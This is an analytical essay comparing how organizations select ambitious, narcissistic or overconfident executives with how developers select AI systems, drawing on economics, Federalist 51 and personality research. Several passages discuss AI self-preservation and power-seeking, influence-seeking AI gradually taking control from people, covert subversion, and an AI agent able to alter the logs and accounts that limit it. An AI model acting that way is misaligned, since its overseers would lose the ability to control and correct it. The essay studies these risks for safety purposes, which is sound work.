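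*Instrumental succession* gives this some support, though it argues for something else. It attributes apparent self-preservation in AI systems to imitation of human behaviour in the training text, which casts doubt on the idea that they develop such aims by planning. A system that imitates a manager clinging to power could still do real damage. It might even exaggerate the human pattern, because novels and newspapers cover ruthless executives more than considerate ones. But the same text also contains loyal deputies and honest experts, and training could bring out their traits instead. Researchers can test this by training a model in one trait and measuring the others.

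Mallen's 2026 clarification of the behavioral selection model should make both camps less sure of their forecasts. Selection rules out some motivations but still leaves a variety, which he illustrates with people. Some people chase titles, wealth and followers far more than others do. Those who like risk are more likely to become entrepreneurs, extreme athletes or criminals. Some want casual relationships while others settle early with one partner, very curious people move from field to field, and some people plan their lives around having children. Evolution favoured each of these motivations in some of our ancestors, and they lead to very different lives today.

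Selection in the distant past also doesn't account for many of people's current motivations, which Mallen attributes to culture. He expects something similar of AI systems once they are stable enough to take part in a culture, though he notes that current ones tend to lose coherence over very long tasks. With better memory and more communication between copies, their motivations could change after release. He also says that his original account neglected reflection, the effect of a system's own reasoning on its aims, and that reflection might turn out to be the dominant cause of those aims.

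Several motivations would lead an AI system to score well when developers select for results, so anyone who predicts power-seeking from that selection needs a further reason to expect it over the others. People who rely on design face a similar problem, because a developer who selects for docile behaviour may get any of several motivations that produce it, and that motivation may not last once the system is deployed.

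## The case that ambition is useful when authority is limited

If nobody can be sure what motivates a well-behaved executive or AI system, an organization can try to make motives matter less. It could hire driven people, let them be as ambitious as they like, and focus on what each of them may do and who can stop them.

### Ambition against ambition

The best-known version of this idea is about governments. In *Federalist No. 51*, written in 1788 to support the proposed United States Constitution, James Madison considered how to keep one branch of government from gradually absorbing the powers of the others. His solution was to give the people in each branch the legal means to resist the other branches and a personal motive to use them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator who wants to be important needs the Senate to be important, so a vain senator may be as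 stubborn as a principled one in resisting a president who takes over the Senate's powers. Madison granted that needing such devices might reflect badly on human nature, but he thought that needing government at all did too, since angels would not need it.

The design depends on officials being independent of those they are meant to resist. Madison warns in *Federalist 51* that if judges relied on the legislature for their pay, their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal". The design also depends on what officials want, because a senator who can gain more by joining the president than by defending the Senate's powers no longer acts as a check on the president.

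Some managers reject Madison's indifference to motive. The investor Ben Horowitz (2010), in *The Right Kind of Ambition*, borrows a distinction from Andy Grove, who ran the chipmaker Intel. The right kind of ambition is for the company, and the executive's own success follows as a by-product. Horowitz thinks it dangerous to rely on senior managers to do "all the right things for all the wrong reasons", as Madison's design relies on officials to do, because no bonus plan is perfect and people also compete for things it doesn't cover, such as promotions.

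Horowitz's main evidence is one hire. He interviewed more than 20 candidates for head of sales at his software company and chose a man who talked about how his old firm had won deals and hardly mentioned himself. Sales rose more than tenfold during the man's time there. Horowitz picked this example himself to illustrate his opinion as a manager, and many other things could have caused the growth.

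### What ambition does for careers and for leadership

Timothy Judge and John Kammeyer-Mueller tested ambition's effect on careers in *On the Value of Aiming High* (2012), using records of 717 people of high ability whom researchers had followed over seven decades. The more ambitious ones got more education, more prestigious jobs and higher incomes. They did not necessarily lead more successful lives, according to an announcement from Judge's university, *Go-getters fall short in happiness and health, new study shows* (Chapla, 2012).

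These findings may not extend to people of ordinary ability, and the measure of ambition was improvised. Its four items, listed in *Striving for success* (Hirschi and Spurk, 2021), cover whether people had a definite purpose in life, what they saw as their worst faults and best qualities, and how ambitious and driven they were. The paper also cites a 2014 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) that found no significant correlation between ambition and salary, although results varied between studies. Part of the problem is that researchers measure different things. One study asked people how many levels they wanted to move up, while another questionnaire counts enjoying talking in front of groups as a sign of ambition.

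Ambitious people who get good jobs also don't necessarily do them better. *A legend in one's own mind* (Alzahawi, Reit and Flynn, 2024) measured the ambition of 472 executives on a leadership course and compared it with 3,830 ratings of their leadership by themselves, their managers, peers and subordinates. More ambitious executives rated themselves as more effective (coefficient 0.13), but ambition was barely related to everyone else's ratings (0.02). The data were about 16 times as likely if ambition was unrelated to other people's ratings as if it was related. Subordinates rated ambitious leaders slightly higher (0.07), though the evidence for this was weak.

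Everyone in the sample was already an executive, and only 37% of those invited took part, so the study can't show how a thoroughly unambitious person would lead. But it weakens the claim that organizations need ambitious people at the top. Ambition seems to help people reach leadership without making them noticeably more effective once there. The better argument for drive may be that driven people look harder for opportunities, which is the benefit economists have modelled.

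### Handing over a decision

A driven subordinate has little reason to look for opportunities if the boss keeps overruling their choices. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this problem mathematically. A boss and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects that look alike at first. Some would do serious harm, so neither wants to choose blindly. Each can put effort into learning what the projects are worth, and each has a favourite. The subordinate may prefer a project because it is less work or better for their career.

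Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss with formal authority can always reverse her subordinate's choice. But if she has learned nothing about the projects, she does best to approve whatever he proposes, and he then has real authority without formal authority. If she hands over formal authority as well, he works harder, because she can no longer discard what he finds. The drawback for her is that his favourite project now goes ahead even when she knows of one she would prefer.

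A simplified example shows when this is worth it. Suppose the boss's favourite project is worth 1 to her and the subordinate's favourite is worth a fraction *a* of that. She has a 0.5 chance of learning what the projects are worth. He has a 0.4 chance if she can overrule him and a 0.8 chance if he is free to decide. The example holds these chances fixed and treats effort as having no downside, whereas in the full model both people adjust how hard they try to find out.

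- If she keeps control, she finds her own favourite half the time, which is worth 0.5 on average. In the other half she approves his proposal if he has one, which adds 0.5 × 0.4 × *a*. The total is 0.5 + 0.2*a*.
- If she delegates, he finds and chooses his favourite with a chance of 0.8, which is worth 0.8*a*. When he finds nothing, he takes her suggestion if she has one, which adds 0.2 × 0.5. The total is 0.8*a* + 0.1.

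Delegating therefore pays only if *a* is more than two thirds.

| Value of his favourite to her (*a*) | She keeps control | She delegates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

So a subordinate's initiative is worth some loss of control when he and his boss want nearly the same thing. Aghion and Tirole note that full delegation may be a mistake if the subordinate could sometimes impose very bad decisions. Suppose, in the example, that his preferred project is usually worth 0.9 to her but occasionally gives her a loss of 100. Delegating is then better for her only if the loss occurs in fewer than about one in 430 of the projects he picks. Keeping formal authority reduces this danger but does not remove it, because she still approves his choice without knowing its worth 20% of the time, whereas under delegation he gets his way 80% of the time.

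With an AI system, the benefit of delegating might disappear. In the example, that benefit comes entirely from the subordinate's chance of success rising from 0.4 to 0.8. People may stop trying when a boss keeps overruling them, but a developer might be able to train an AI system to search just as hard whether or not it gets to decide. If the system's chance of success were 0.8 in both cases, keeping control would yield 0.5 + 0.4*a*, which is never worse than delegating as long as *a* is at most 1. The reason to let the system decide would then be to save the supervisor's time, which the example leaves out.

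Aghion and Tirole show that a boss who has many subordinates, or who must decide quickly, investigates less and approves more. In their model, the best-run firm even gives its boss more subordinates than she can properly supervise, because this convinces them that she won't interfere. A person supervising fifty fast AI agents would likewise approve most of what they propose, and the agents' real authority would grow without anyone deciding that it should.

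### Where to set the limits

Organizations can delegate some decisions and keep others. Aghion and Tirole expect a boss to delegate decisions that matter little to the boss, or on which the boss can trust the subordinate. They think this fits what firms do, since divisions often make their own decisions about manufacturing and purchasing while headquarters keeps control of long-term investment and bargaining with unions.

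A boss can also let a subordinate act without asking and review the decision afterwards. Stopping a project already under way causes a loss, so she does it only when letting the project continue would cause a larger one. Aghion and Tirole compare this to impeaching a president. This arrangement would suit AI agents that do many small jobs, provided that somebody reviews the work and the damage can be undone. A later review does little good if an agent has deleted a database or published a password.

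Their model also shows why some limits reduce initiative less than others. It covers choices where nobody knows the right answer in advance, and closer supervision of those choices discourages effort. When everyone knows beforehand what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement, closer checking improves behaviour. A firm can therefore let an ambitious manager choose projects freely and still audit expenses strictly. Similarly, a developer could let an agent decide how to fix a program while checking every use of a password. This is the most practical form of the case for authorized scope, because it doesn't require making people or AI systems less ambitious.

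### What the economics says about AI

Economists call conflicts of this sort principal-agent problems, where the principal wants work done and the agent does it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) proposes studying how AI systems come to pursue the wrong goals by using economists' work on contracts that don't cover every eventuality, such as a delivery of peas turning out to be rotten. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the same economics to AI agents that hide information from people or one another. It argues that economists had already defined behaviours that AI researchers now call "covert subversion" and "deferred subversion".

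The economist Robin Hanson takes some reassurance from this research. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* he replies to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who fears that influence-seeking AI systems could gradually take control from people. Agents can earn extra money, called agency rents, when the principal they work for and rival agents cannot see everything they know and do. Hanson points out that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and in that sense infinitely smart, yet typically find only modest rents. He therefore puts the burden of argument on those who think AI would be radically different.

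Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to help run the kingdom, and doubts that more capable helpers would leave the child worse off. Cotra's eight-year-old heir is in nearly the same position but faces ruin. Hanson changes only the helpers' capability, while Cotra worries about helpers whose aims the child can't detect. Hanson's own list of things that make agents harder to manage includes hidden actions and easy coordination among agents. Both could apply to AI. For example, copies of one model might coordinate more easily than strangers competing for a job.

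In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined Hanson's argument and concluded that existing models give little evidence either way. After a long search and conversations with specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Results also depend heavily on each model's details, so a finding about one kind of job may not hold for another. And agency rents measure what an agent gains from the job, not what it does with the gains. If an employee buys a gun with her wages and later shoots her employer, the shooting doesn't count as a rent.

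Their most important objection is that nearly all the models assume the principal knows every action the agent could take. Even an infinitely smart agent in such a model only picks the best option from a fixed list. People who worry about AI accidents fear that a capable system will find an action the principal never considered. Economists have also studied how best to restrict an agent's options without using pay. This research seems relevant to authorized scope, but as Carlier and Davidson point out, it assumes that the restrictions hold.

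Hanson answered in the comments that every theory makes assumptions and that critics could dismiss any field this way. He argued that real employers often fail to foresee what their staff might do, so economists would have had good reason to include this in their models if the models had failed without it. Carlier and Davidson replied that the economists they had consulted thought little could be learned from such models, because the conclusions followed almost directly from the assumptions. Hanson is right that a simple model can be useful, but one that assumes the principal has foreseen every action can't show how often real principals will fail to do so.

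### Limits the agent can remove

In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong objects that Hanson's argument depends entirely on institutions or rivals being able to stop AI systems from abusing their position. Human agents, he writes, betray their principals "when they can get away with it". Even people's chances of getting away with it depend on how well boards, audits and dismissal work. Armstrong claims only that nobody should count on institutions to succeed against powerful AI systems, not that they would fail.

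Carlier and Davidson think enforcement is plausible while AI systems are about as smart as people, or if other powerful AI systems help. They also expect people to stop using AI systems that can't be held to an agreement. One reader doubted that people would notice so quickly that an agreement couldn't be enforced. Another argued that enforcement is the wrong worry, because developers will assign tasks to AI systems by setting their motivations, which requires no court. That would solve the problem if developers could set motivations reliably, but then they would have much less need to limit the systems' authority.

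Carlier and Davidson suggest that military security may be a closer parallel than ordinary employment, because guards have killed the kings and presidents they were protecting. A guard needs a weapon to do the job, and can use the same weapon to end the ruler's authority. Madison wrote that the provision for defence must match the danger of attack, and his officials could resist one another because no branch held all the means of resistance. An AI agent that maintains a company's computers may likewise need access to the logs that record its actions and the accounts that limit them. If it can change both, only its own choice keeps it within its authorized scope.

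## Do selfish and manipulative people rise faster?

An organization needs enforceable limits more if the people who reach its senior posts are unusually selfish or manipulative. Research on careers suggests that such people have at most a small advantage in reaching those posts. Groups are slightly more likely to see narcissistic people as leaders, and people with psychopathic traits are slightly more likely to become leaders. But in the best long-term studies, people who had been selfish and combative as students held no more power in their late thirties than people who had been kind.

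### Narcissism and first impressions

Grijalva and colleagues pooled 18 samples, with 3,131 people, and found a correlation of 0.16 between narcissism and leadership emergence. If promotion had the same correlation with narcissism at a firm that promoted 100 of its 200 employees, 58 of those promoted would come from the more narcissistic half of the staff and 42 from the less narcissistic half, by Funder and Ozer's conversion. Their closer approximation for a continuous trait gives about 55 and 45. The correlation between narcissism and leadership effectiveness, from 32 samples, was only 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

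Both figures include a correction for measurement error. Questionnaires and ratings are noisy, and noise makes a correlation look smaller than it is, so researchers scale the result up. Before this correction, the correlation with emergence was 0.12.

Most of these emergence studies did not look at promotion. Twelve of the 18 samples consisted of undergraduates, who typically took part in an exercise such as a group discussion with no appointed leader. Someone then rated how much each person had come across as a leader. The corrected correlation was 0.17 for undergraduates and 0.12 for working adults.

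Narcissists also seem to lose some of their appeal as people get to know them. The correlation was 0.18 when raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known the person longer. Only five samples covered longer acquaintance, and the margins of error overlap, so the drop could be due to chance. But it fits an earlier experiment by Paulhus, in which groups of students met for several weeks. The students described narcissistic members as confident and entertaining after the first meeting, but as hostile, arrogant and cold by the end.

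The link between narcissism and leader emergence disappears (the coefficient is −0.03) once extraversion, the tendency to be sociable, assertive and energetic, is held constant. Narcissism correlates with extraversion at 0.55, and extraversion correlates with emergence at 0.33. If groups chose leaders purely for extraversion, narcissism would still correlate with emergence at about 0.18 (0.55 × 0.33), slightly more than the 0.16 that Grijalva and colleagues found.

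This is a case of correlated selection. The groups seem to have wanted outgoing, assertive people, and got some extra narcissism because it tends to go with those traits. A firm could therefore avoid the side effect if it could tell modest extraverts from narcissistic ones, but the finding does not show that selecting for drive is harmless.

Narcissistic leaders tend to think they lead well, but their supervisors and peers mostly rate them no differently from other leaders. The correlation between narcissism and rated effectiveness was 0.29 when leaders rated themselves, 0.04 when supervisors rated them, and 0.02 when peers did. *Personality and good business judgement*, a 2025 study of 2,342 people, suggests a reason narcissism helps people become leaders without making them effective. People who scored high on narcissistic boldness tended to have slightly lower cognitive ability, and they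 may convince themselves and others that they are cleverer than they are.

### Why the best leaders may be moderately narcissistic

The correlation between narcissism and leadership effectiveness can be near zero even if the two are related. If leaders with moderate narcissism were more effective than those with low or high narcissism, the upward and downward trends could cancel out. Researchers call this pattern an inverted U.

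Grijalva and colleagues tested for an inverted U between narcissism and leadership in six samples of working adults (1,713 people) whose supervisors had rated their leadership. The curve bent downwards in all six samples but was statistically significant in only two. The average effect was −0.06 (confidence interval −0.11 to −0.01), where a negative number means that moderately narcissistic leaders were rated higher than those at either extreme. Extraversion did not explain the curve.

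The paper's explanation is that a narcissism questionnaire mixes mild statements with extreme ones. Many people agree with "I have a natural talent for influencing people", and that confidence probably helps a leader. Only high scorers tend to agree with "I will usually show off if I get the chance". A moderate score therefore reflects useful self-assurance, while a high score also reflects showing off and exploiting people.

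An effect of −0.06 is much too small for a firm to use in judging which candidate has the right amount of narcissism. But it suggests that selecting moderately for self-assurance may do an organization little harm, while selecting very hard for it could eventually produce worse leaders.

### Psychopathy is partly boldness

The largest review of the evidence found much less support for the idea that psychopaths rise by manipulation than some recent research implies. *The Dark Triad traits in the South African workplace*, published in 2025, still introduces psychopaths as people whose skill at deceit and manipulation allows them "to ascend".

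*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined 92 studies of psychopathy and leadership. According to Landay and Harms's article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders, and their employees strongly disliked them.

The averages combine different results for men and women. According to the paper's abstract, which Medical Brief reprints, psychopathic tendencies in men had weak positive correlations with emergence and effectiveness. In women, they had almost no correlation with emergence and a negative one with effectiveness. In Medical Xpress' *No, we're not all working for a bunch of psychopaths* (2018), Harms interprets this as a double standard, with men "getting away with it", since the effectiveness scores came largely from colleagues'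 ratings.

*Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life* reports a correlation of 0.13 between psychopathic traits and the number of leadership positions held, among 3,387 people in a community survey. The correlation between these traits and income was slightly negative (−0.06).

The survey also scored separate parts of psychopathy. Fearless dominance, which is close to boldness, correlated with leadership positions at 0.15, while coldheartedness correlated at only 0.05. The two traits correlated with each other at 0.53. If organizations chose people for boldness and ignored coldness, coldness would still correlate with leadership at about 0.15 × 0.53, or 0.08. The actual correlation is a little lower, so coldness itself does not seem to have helped people become leaders and may have slightly hindered them. As with narcissism and extraversion, the unpleasant trait seems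 to be linked to leadership because it often accompanies a more attractive one.

Boldness by itself may be good for an organization. *Can Psychopathy Be Adaptive at Work*, a 2020 study that surveyed employees twice, found that people who described themselves as bold in the first survey had higher job performance in the second (coefficient 0.32). Subordinates reported less abusive leadership from managers they saw as bold, and more from managers they saw as mean or impulsive. A questionnaire that combines boldness and meanness into one score can therefore make "psychopathy" look useful at work when only boldness is useful.

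Small studies sometimes find the opposite. *Leader emergence and affective empathy*, a 2020 study of 96 people, found that those higher in psychopathy were less likely to emerge as leaders (a correlation of −0.25). It also found a correlation of 0.25 between emerging as a leader and "personalized power", which usually means wanting power for one's own benefit. That is closer to power-seeking than anything on a dark triad questionnaire. With so few participants, the margin of error is about 0.2 in either direction, so neither result should count for much until someone repeats the study.

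### Ordinary performance, worse conduct

Selection on results is supposed to reward what people achieve, rather than the impressions that determine who emerges as a leader. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) used 245 samples with 43,907 people to examine how the three traits relate to job performance and to misconduct such as theft, sabotage and abuse of colleagues.

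| Trait | Correlation with job performance | Correlation with misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | −0.07 | 0.25 |
| Narcissism | −0.03 | 0.43 |
| Psychopathy | −0.10 | 0.07 |

None of the traits is associated with better job performance. A firm that promoted people strictly on performance should therefore end up with slightly fewer manipulative and psychopathic managers than it started with. This is evidence against the simplest version of the comparison with AI, that rewarding results favours bad character because bad character improves results.

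Narcissists do their jobs about as well as other people but misbehave considerably more. The correlation of 0.43 in the misconduct column is large for this field. In these data, at least, a firm that selects only on performance would mostly fail to remove narcissists, because it would have almost no way to tell them from conscientious colleagues. This is a weaker criticism than saying that the firm promotes them, but it still has to deal with their misconduct.

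This kind of misconduct can continue after promotion. *No Regard for Those Who Need It* (2018) found a correlation of 0.24 between supervisors' psychopathy scores and how self-serving their subordinates rated them.

Some of the figures from O'Boyle and colleagues may not apply to managers. Many of the psychopathy samples consisted of police officers or cadets. Among people with authority over others, narcissism was more negatively related to performance, and psychopathy was less strongly related to misconduct. O'Boyle and colleagues warn that adding or removing a few studies could change these comparisons.

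### Following students into their careers

Most of this research measures personality and leadership at about the same time, so it can't show whether the trait or the power came first. To find out, researchers have to measure personality before people have any power and later see who gains it.

*People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020) reports two studies of people who had filled in personality questionnaires for course credit as undergraduates or business students. The researchers contacted the same people in 2018, about 14 years later on average. They focused on disagreeableness, a tendency to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish, which overlaps with the dark triad but is not identical to it. They publicly registered their analysis plans in advance, which makes it harder to try many analyses and report only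 the one that works.

They measured power by people's influence over important decisions, control over subordinates and rank. In the second study, 540 coworkers also rated the participants' influence, and their ratings agreed well with the participants' own.

| | First study (457 people) | Second study (214 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion and later power | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Disagreeableness and later power | 0.05 | 0.02 |

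The coefficients for disagreeableness are too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also checked whether disagreeableness helped men more than women, or helped more in large organizations or in harsh, political ones, and found no clear difference. Moderately disagreeable people did no better than those at either extreme.

The second study suggests why disagreeable people neither gained nor lost power. They were more intimidating, which went with having more power, but they were also less generous and less concerned about colleagues, which went with having less. Anderson and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in disagreeableness (roughly the gap between an average person and someone more disagreeable than five people in six) raised power by 0.11 standard deviations through intimidation and lowered it by 0.16 through poor relations with colleagues. These two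 estimates are less secure than the main result because coworkers rated behaviour and influence in the same survey, and they might well describe someone as intimidating because that person is powerful.

Of the behaviours measured, building alliances with influential people was most strongly related to power (0.49). Disagreeable people did not do more of this, but extraverts did. Extraverts also worked more competently, helped others more and were slightly more intimidating.

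These studies are the best evidence available on whether selfish people rise faster, but they leave room for a small effect. The margins of error for disagreeableness run from −0.04 to 0.14 in the first study and from −0.12 to 0.15 in the second. A true effect of 0.12, the same size as the uncorrected correlation between narcissism and emergence, falls within both ranges. About a third of the people contacted for the first study replied, and the response rate for the second is unknown. All the participants had attended selective American universities. Their average age was 38, so few would have become chief executives yet, and the studies can't show who wins the last few promotions. A skilful manipulator who is pleasant to everyone might also score low on quarrelsomeness.

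Anderson and colleagues point out that finding no effect is not entirely good news, because disagreeable people can do a lot of damage in powerful posts and organizations apparently appoint them as often as anyone else. Other research suggests that having power makes people behave more disagreeably, which may be why so many people believe that nastiness pays. If so, the nastiness people see in executives comes more from holding the job than from how executives are selected.

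### How many executives are psychopaths?

Claims about the share of psychopaths among executives are much more dramatic than the correlations. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* notes that published figures for particular groups reach 6%, 12% and 21%. The 12% figure appeared in the headline of Croom's 2021 Fortune article, *12% of corporate leaders are psychopaths*. CBS News' *Where the psychopaths are* reported that as many as one in five corporate executives are psychopaths, compared with one in a hundred people in general.

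The one-in-five figure comes from forensic psychologist Nathan Brooks's survey of 261 people, whom CBS News called senior US executives. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) lists what appears to be the same sample, but describes it as 261 purchasing and supply professionals who belonged to an Australian organization. If it is the same sample, many of them may not have been executives.

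The threshold was also low. The survey counted people as psychopaths if they scored 65 or more on a scale where the average is normally 50 and the standard deviation 10. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7% of the general public would reach 65. The sample's 21% would still be high, but the right comparison is with that figure, not the 1% that much stricter assessments find.

A journal later retracted a paper by Brooks and his supervisor, Katarina Fritzon, that repeated the one-in-five claim (Retraction Watch, 2018). The retraction followed an investigation at their university, and Fritzon said she had inadvertently paraphrased another person's dissertation. Because the stated reason was borrowed text, the retraction doesn't show that the survey's numbers were wrong. The doubts about the sample and the threshold are better reasons to distrust the figure.

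Robert Hare said in Truthdig's *1 in 10 Wall Streeters Is a Psychopath* that neither he nor his colleagues were the source of another popular claim, that one in ten people on Wall Street is a psychopath. Babiak and colleagues used Hare's checklist to study 203 managers, and about 4% scored high enough for researchers to describe them as psychopathic. Hare said that nobody could generalize from this result to managers, chief executives or the financial industry, because the companies had picked the participants and the sample was not random.

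Sanz-García and colleagues pooled 15 studies and estimated that 4.5% of adults are psychopaths. The estimate was only 1.2% when they used Hare's full checklist, the usual standard. Two of the studies counted students as psychopaths if they scored 3 or more on half of 16 questionnaire items. Psychopathy was more common in samples from organizations than in community samples, but only three samples came from companies or professional bodies, and none of those was a random sample of executives. They were the managers Babiak studied, the purchasing professionals, and 204 employees of an Australian advertising agency.

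The headline that chief executives are "the most psychopathic profession" seems to rest on an online questionnaire that 5,400 people in Britain completed. Chief executives had the highest average score, but priests, chefs and civil servants were also in the top ten. A ranking of averages does not show how many people in any profession are psychopaths, and people who choose to take an online psychopathy test may be unusual.

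No reliable figure exists for the share of executives who are psychopaths. Credé, who co-reviewed the 92 studies, told Iowa State University (2018) that there is "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite. Yet his team warned that the rate at which people with psychopathic tendencies reach management "can be quite dramatic" if organizations do not screen for them. Both statements can be true, because a weak correlation between these tendencies and becoming a manager has little effect on managers' average level but can considerably change how many have extreme levels.

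### The arithmetic of correlated selection

Suppose an organization ranks everyone on some scale, such as how much they seem like leaders, and picks the top 1%. Suppose also that scores on this scale and on an unwanted trait both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that the relation between them is linear. A reasonable definition of an extreme score is one more than two standard deviations above the average, which about 2.3% of people have.

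People in the top 1% score on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean on the scale used to choose them. Their average on the unwanted trait is above the mean by 2.67 times the correlation between the scale and the trait. If the correlation is 0.16, that is 0.43 standard deviations. The same assumptions also give the share of those chosen who have extreme scores on the trait.

| Correlation | Rise in the average (standard deviations) | Share with extreme scores | A finding of this size |
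|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.3% | None |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 3.1% | Disagreeableness and later power, in the first study by Anderson and colleagues |
| 0.07 | 0.19 | 3.5% | An illustration of a very weak link |
| 0.13 | 0.35 | 4.8% | Psychopathic traits and leadership positions held |
| 0.16 | 0.43 | 5.6% | Narcissism and leadership emergence |
| 0.33 | 0.88 | 11.9% | Extraversion and leadership emergence |

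With a correlation of 0.16, a company with 200 executives would have about 11 who are extremely narcissistic, more than double the four or five expected by chance. That could make a great difference to the people who work for them. But anyone who assumed that a given executive was extremely narcissistic would be wrong 94% of the time.

The calculation probably overstates the effect in real firms. It uses the corrected correlation, but promotion boards work from noisy impressions. The uncorrected correlation of 0.12 would give about 4.5%. The calculation also assumes that the relationship stays linear to the end of the scale, but extremely narcissistic people may put others off. The effect is also smaller when firms are less selective. If a firm picks the top 10% instead of the top 1%, the share of extreme narcissists rises to only about 4.1%.

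Repeated promotions could add to the effect, depending on how independent the decisions are. Suppose a firm promotes one person in ten, and later promotes one in ten of those. If both decisions depend on the same lasting impression, this is the same as picking the top 1% at once, and 5.6% of the people promoted twice are extreme. If a new board forms its own impression each time, with the same correlation of 0.16, the share reaches about 7% after two rounds and 11% after three.

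But colleagues learn about one another between promotions. If the correlation falls to 0.09 by the second round, as it did for raters who had known someone for more than a week, the share after two rounds is about 5.6% instead of 7%. A round based on job performance could even reverse the trend. O'Boyle and colleagues found a correlation of −0.10 between psychopathy and job performance, at which promoting the best-performing tenth would cut the share of people with extreme psychopathy scores from 2.3% to about 1.4%. So an organization could accumulate narcissists by promoting people several times on how they come across, but this shouldn't happen if it measures their work accurately.

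The same formula applies when an AI developer chooses among finished versions of a model, but the selection is usually milder. The best of six versions scores on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so an unwanted trait that has a correlation of 0.16 with that score would rise by about 0.2 standard deviations. The formula does not cover training, which could produce a much larger shift or none.

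## Does rewarding results favour overconfidence, luck and rule-breaking?

Promoting people based on accurate measures of their work should keep manipulative people from accumulating in senior jobs, but firms seldom measure the quality of work directly. They see sales, profits and finished projects, which depend on ability, luck, how much risk people took and whether they followed the rules. A firm that promotes people for results may therefore end up with overconfident, lucky or dishonest managers, even if none of them is a narcissist or a psychopath.

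### Why a sensible board promotes gamblers

Goel and Thakor (2008), in *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance*, built a mathematical model of the contest to become chief executive. According to Guenzel and Malmendier (2020), in *Behavioral Corporate Finance*, it works like this:

1. Several managers compete for the post, and each has already run a project.
2. The managers differ in ability, which the board cannot see. They all dislike risk, but some are overconfident and underestimate how risky their projects are.
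3. The overconfident managers therefore choose riskier projects, which produce more extreme results, both good and bad.
4. The board sees only how well each project paid off. Able managers tend to get better payoffs, so the board appoints the manager with the highest one.
5. Risky projects produce more than their share of the highest payoffs, so an overconfident manager is more likely to get the post than a rational one.

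The board in this model serves its shareholders as well as it can. It knows that some candidates are probably overconfident but can't tell which, and the highest payoff is still its best evidence of ability.

Suppose ten managers have equal ability and equal average results. The results of nine of them vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 1. The tenth takes more risk, so hers have a standard deviation of 1.5. If results follow a bell curve, she will have the best result of the ten about 18% of the time, although she is no better than the others. She will also have the worst result about 18% of the time, but a board choosing a chief executive pays little attention to the worst results.

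Risk-takers have a greater advantage in larger contests, even if the proportion of risk-takers stays the same. This table shows the chance that a risk-taker wins when one manager in ten is a risk-taker.

| Spread of a risk-taker's results | Best of 10 managers | Best of 100 managers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as everyone else) | 10% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 42% |
| 2 | 24% | 68% |

A risk-taker can also come first with worse judgement. If the tenth manager's results averaged half a unit below her colleagues', she would still come first about 11% of the time, slightly more often than any one of them. This matches Goel and Thakor's finding that overconfident managers are more likely to be promoted, even though they sometimes make investments that destroy value.

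Guenzel and Malmendier point out that firms hold similar contests at lower levels. If each contest favours overconfidence, the candidates for the top job will already be more overconfident than the staff as a whole. Guenzel and Malmendier also note that anything that changes how much risk managers take would have the same effect. For instance, a manager who isn't overconfident might still take too much risk by judging a dangerous project by the standard the company uses for its ordinary ones.

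### When overconfidence is worth having

A board might also want some overconfidence to offset managers' caution. Managers who dislike risk turn down projects that would be good for shareholders, because they could lose their jobs if a project fails, while a shareholder with money in many firms can absorb the loss.

Suppose a project makes 3 million if it succeeds and loses 2 million if it fails. It makes money on average if its chance of success is above 40%. A cautious manager might insist on 50% and reject some good projects. If that manager overestimates every chance by 10 percentage points, the two errors cancel out, and he accepts exactly the projects worth doing. If he overestimates by 30 points, he will accept projects with a real chance of only 20%, which lose a million on average.

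In Goel and Thakor's model, too, a risk-averse chief executive's overconfidence raises the firm's value only up to a point. Overconfident chief executives also invest too little in gathering information, and the board eventually fires both the excessively timid and the excessively overconfident. Guenzel and Malmendier cite some evidence that overconfidence can help real firms. In research by Hirshleifer and colleagues, overconfident chief executives were valuable particularly in innovative industries, where firms have to commit to risky projects.

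So a firm that promotes on results may benefit from some of the overconfidence it selects for. But the contest doesn't limit overconfidence to the amount that helps the firm. In the table, managers with a spread of 2 win more often than managers with a spread of 1.5, whether or not the extra risk is good for the firm.

### Overconfidence in real firms

Firms seem to favour confident executives when they promote from within. *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* (2020) measured overconfidence using executives' stock options. Such measures usually count executives as overconfident if they keep options they could profitably cash in, since waiting ties even more of their wealth to one company. Firms that hired internally were more likely to choose the more confident candidate. Overconfident executives were also more likely to become chief executive where boards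 were entrenched or busy. The paper's interpretation is that such boards mistake luck for skill.

Those boards may be doing worse than the board in Goel and Thakor's model, which promotes overconfident managers even though it makes the best use of what it can see. However, executives may keep their options because they know good news about the company, so the measure could misclassify well-informed executives as overconfident. Guenzel and Malmendier also warn that nobody has used data on how boards choose chief executives to show convincingly that boards themselves are biased. But they cite an estimate that overconfident chief executives are seven times as likely as others to appoint an overconfident finance chief. That would help overconfidence spread through senior management even without a contest.

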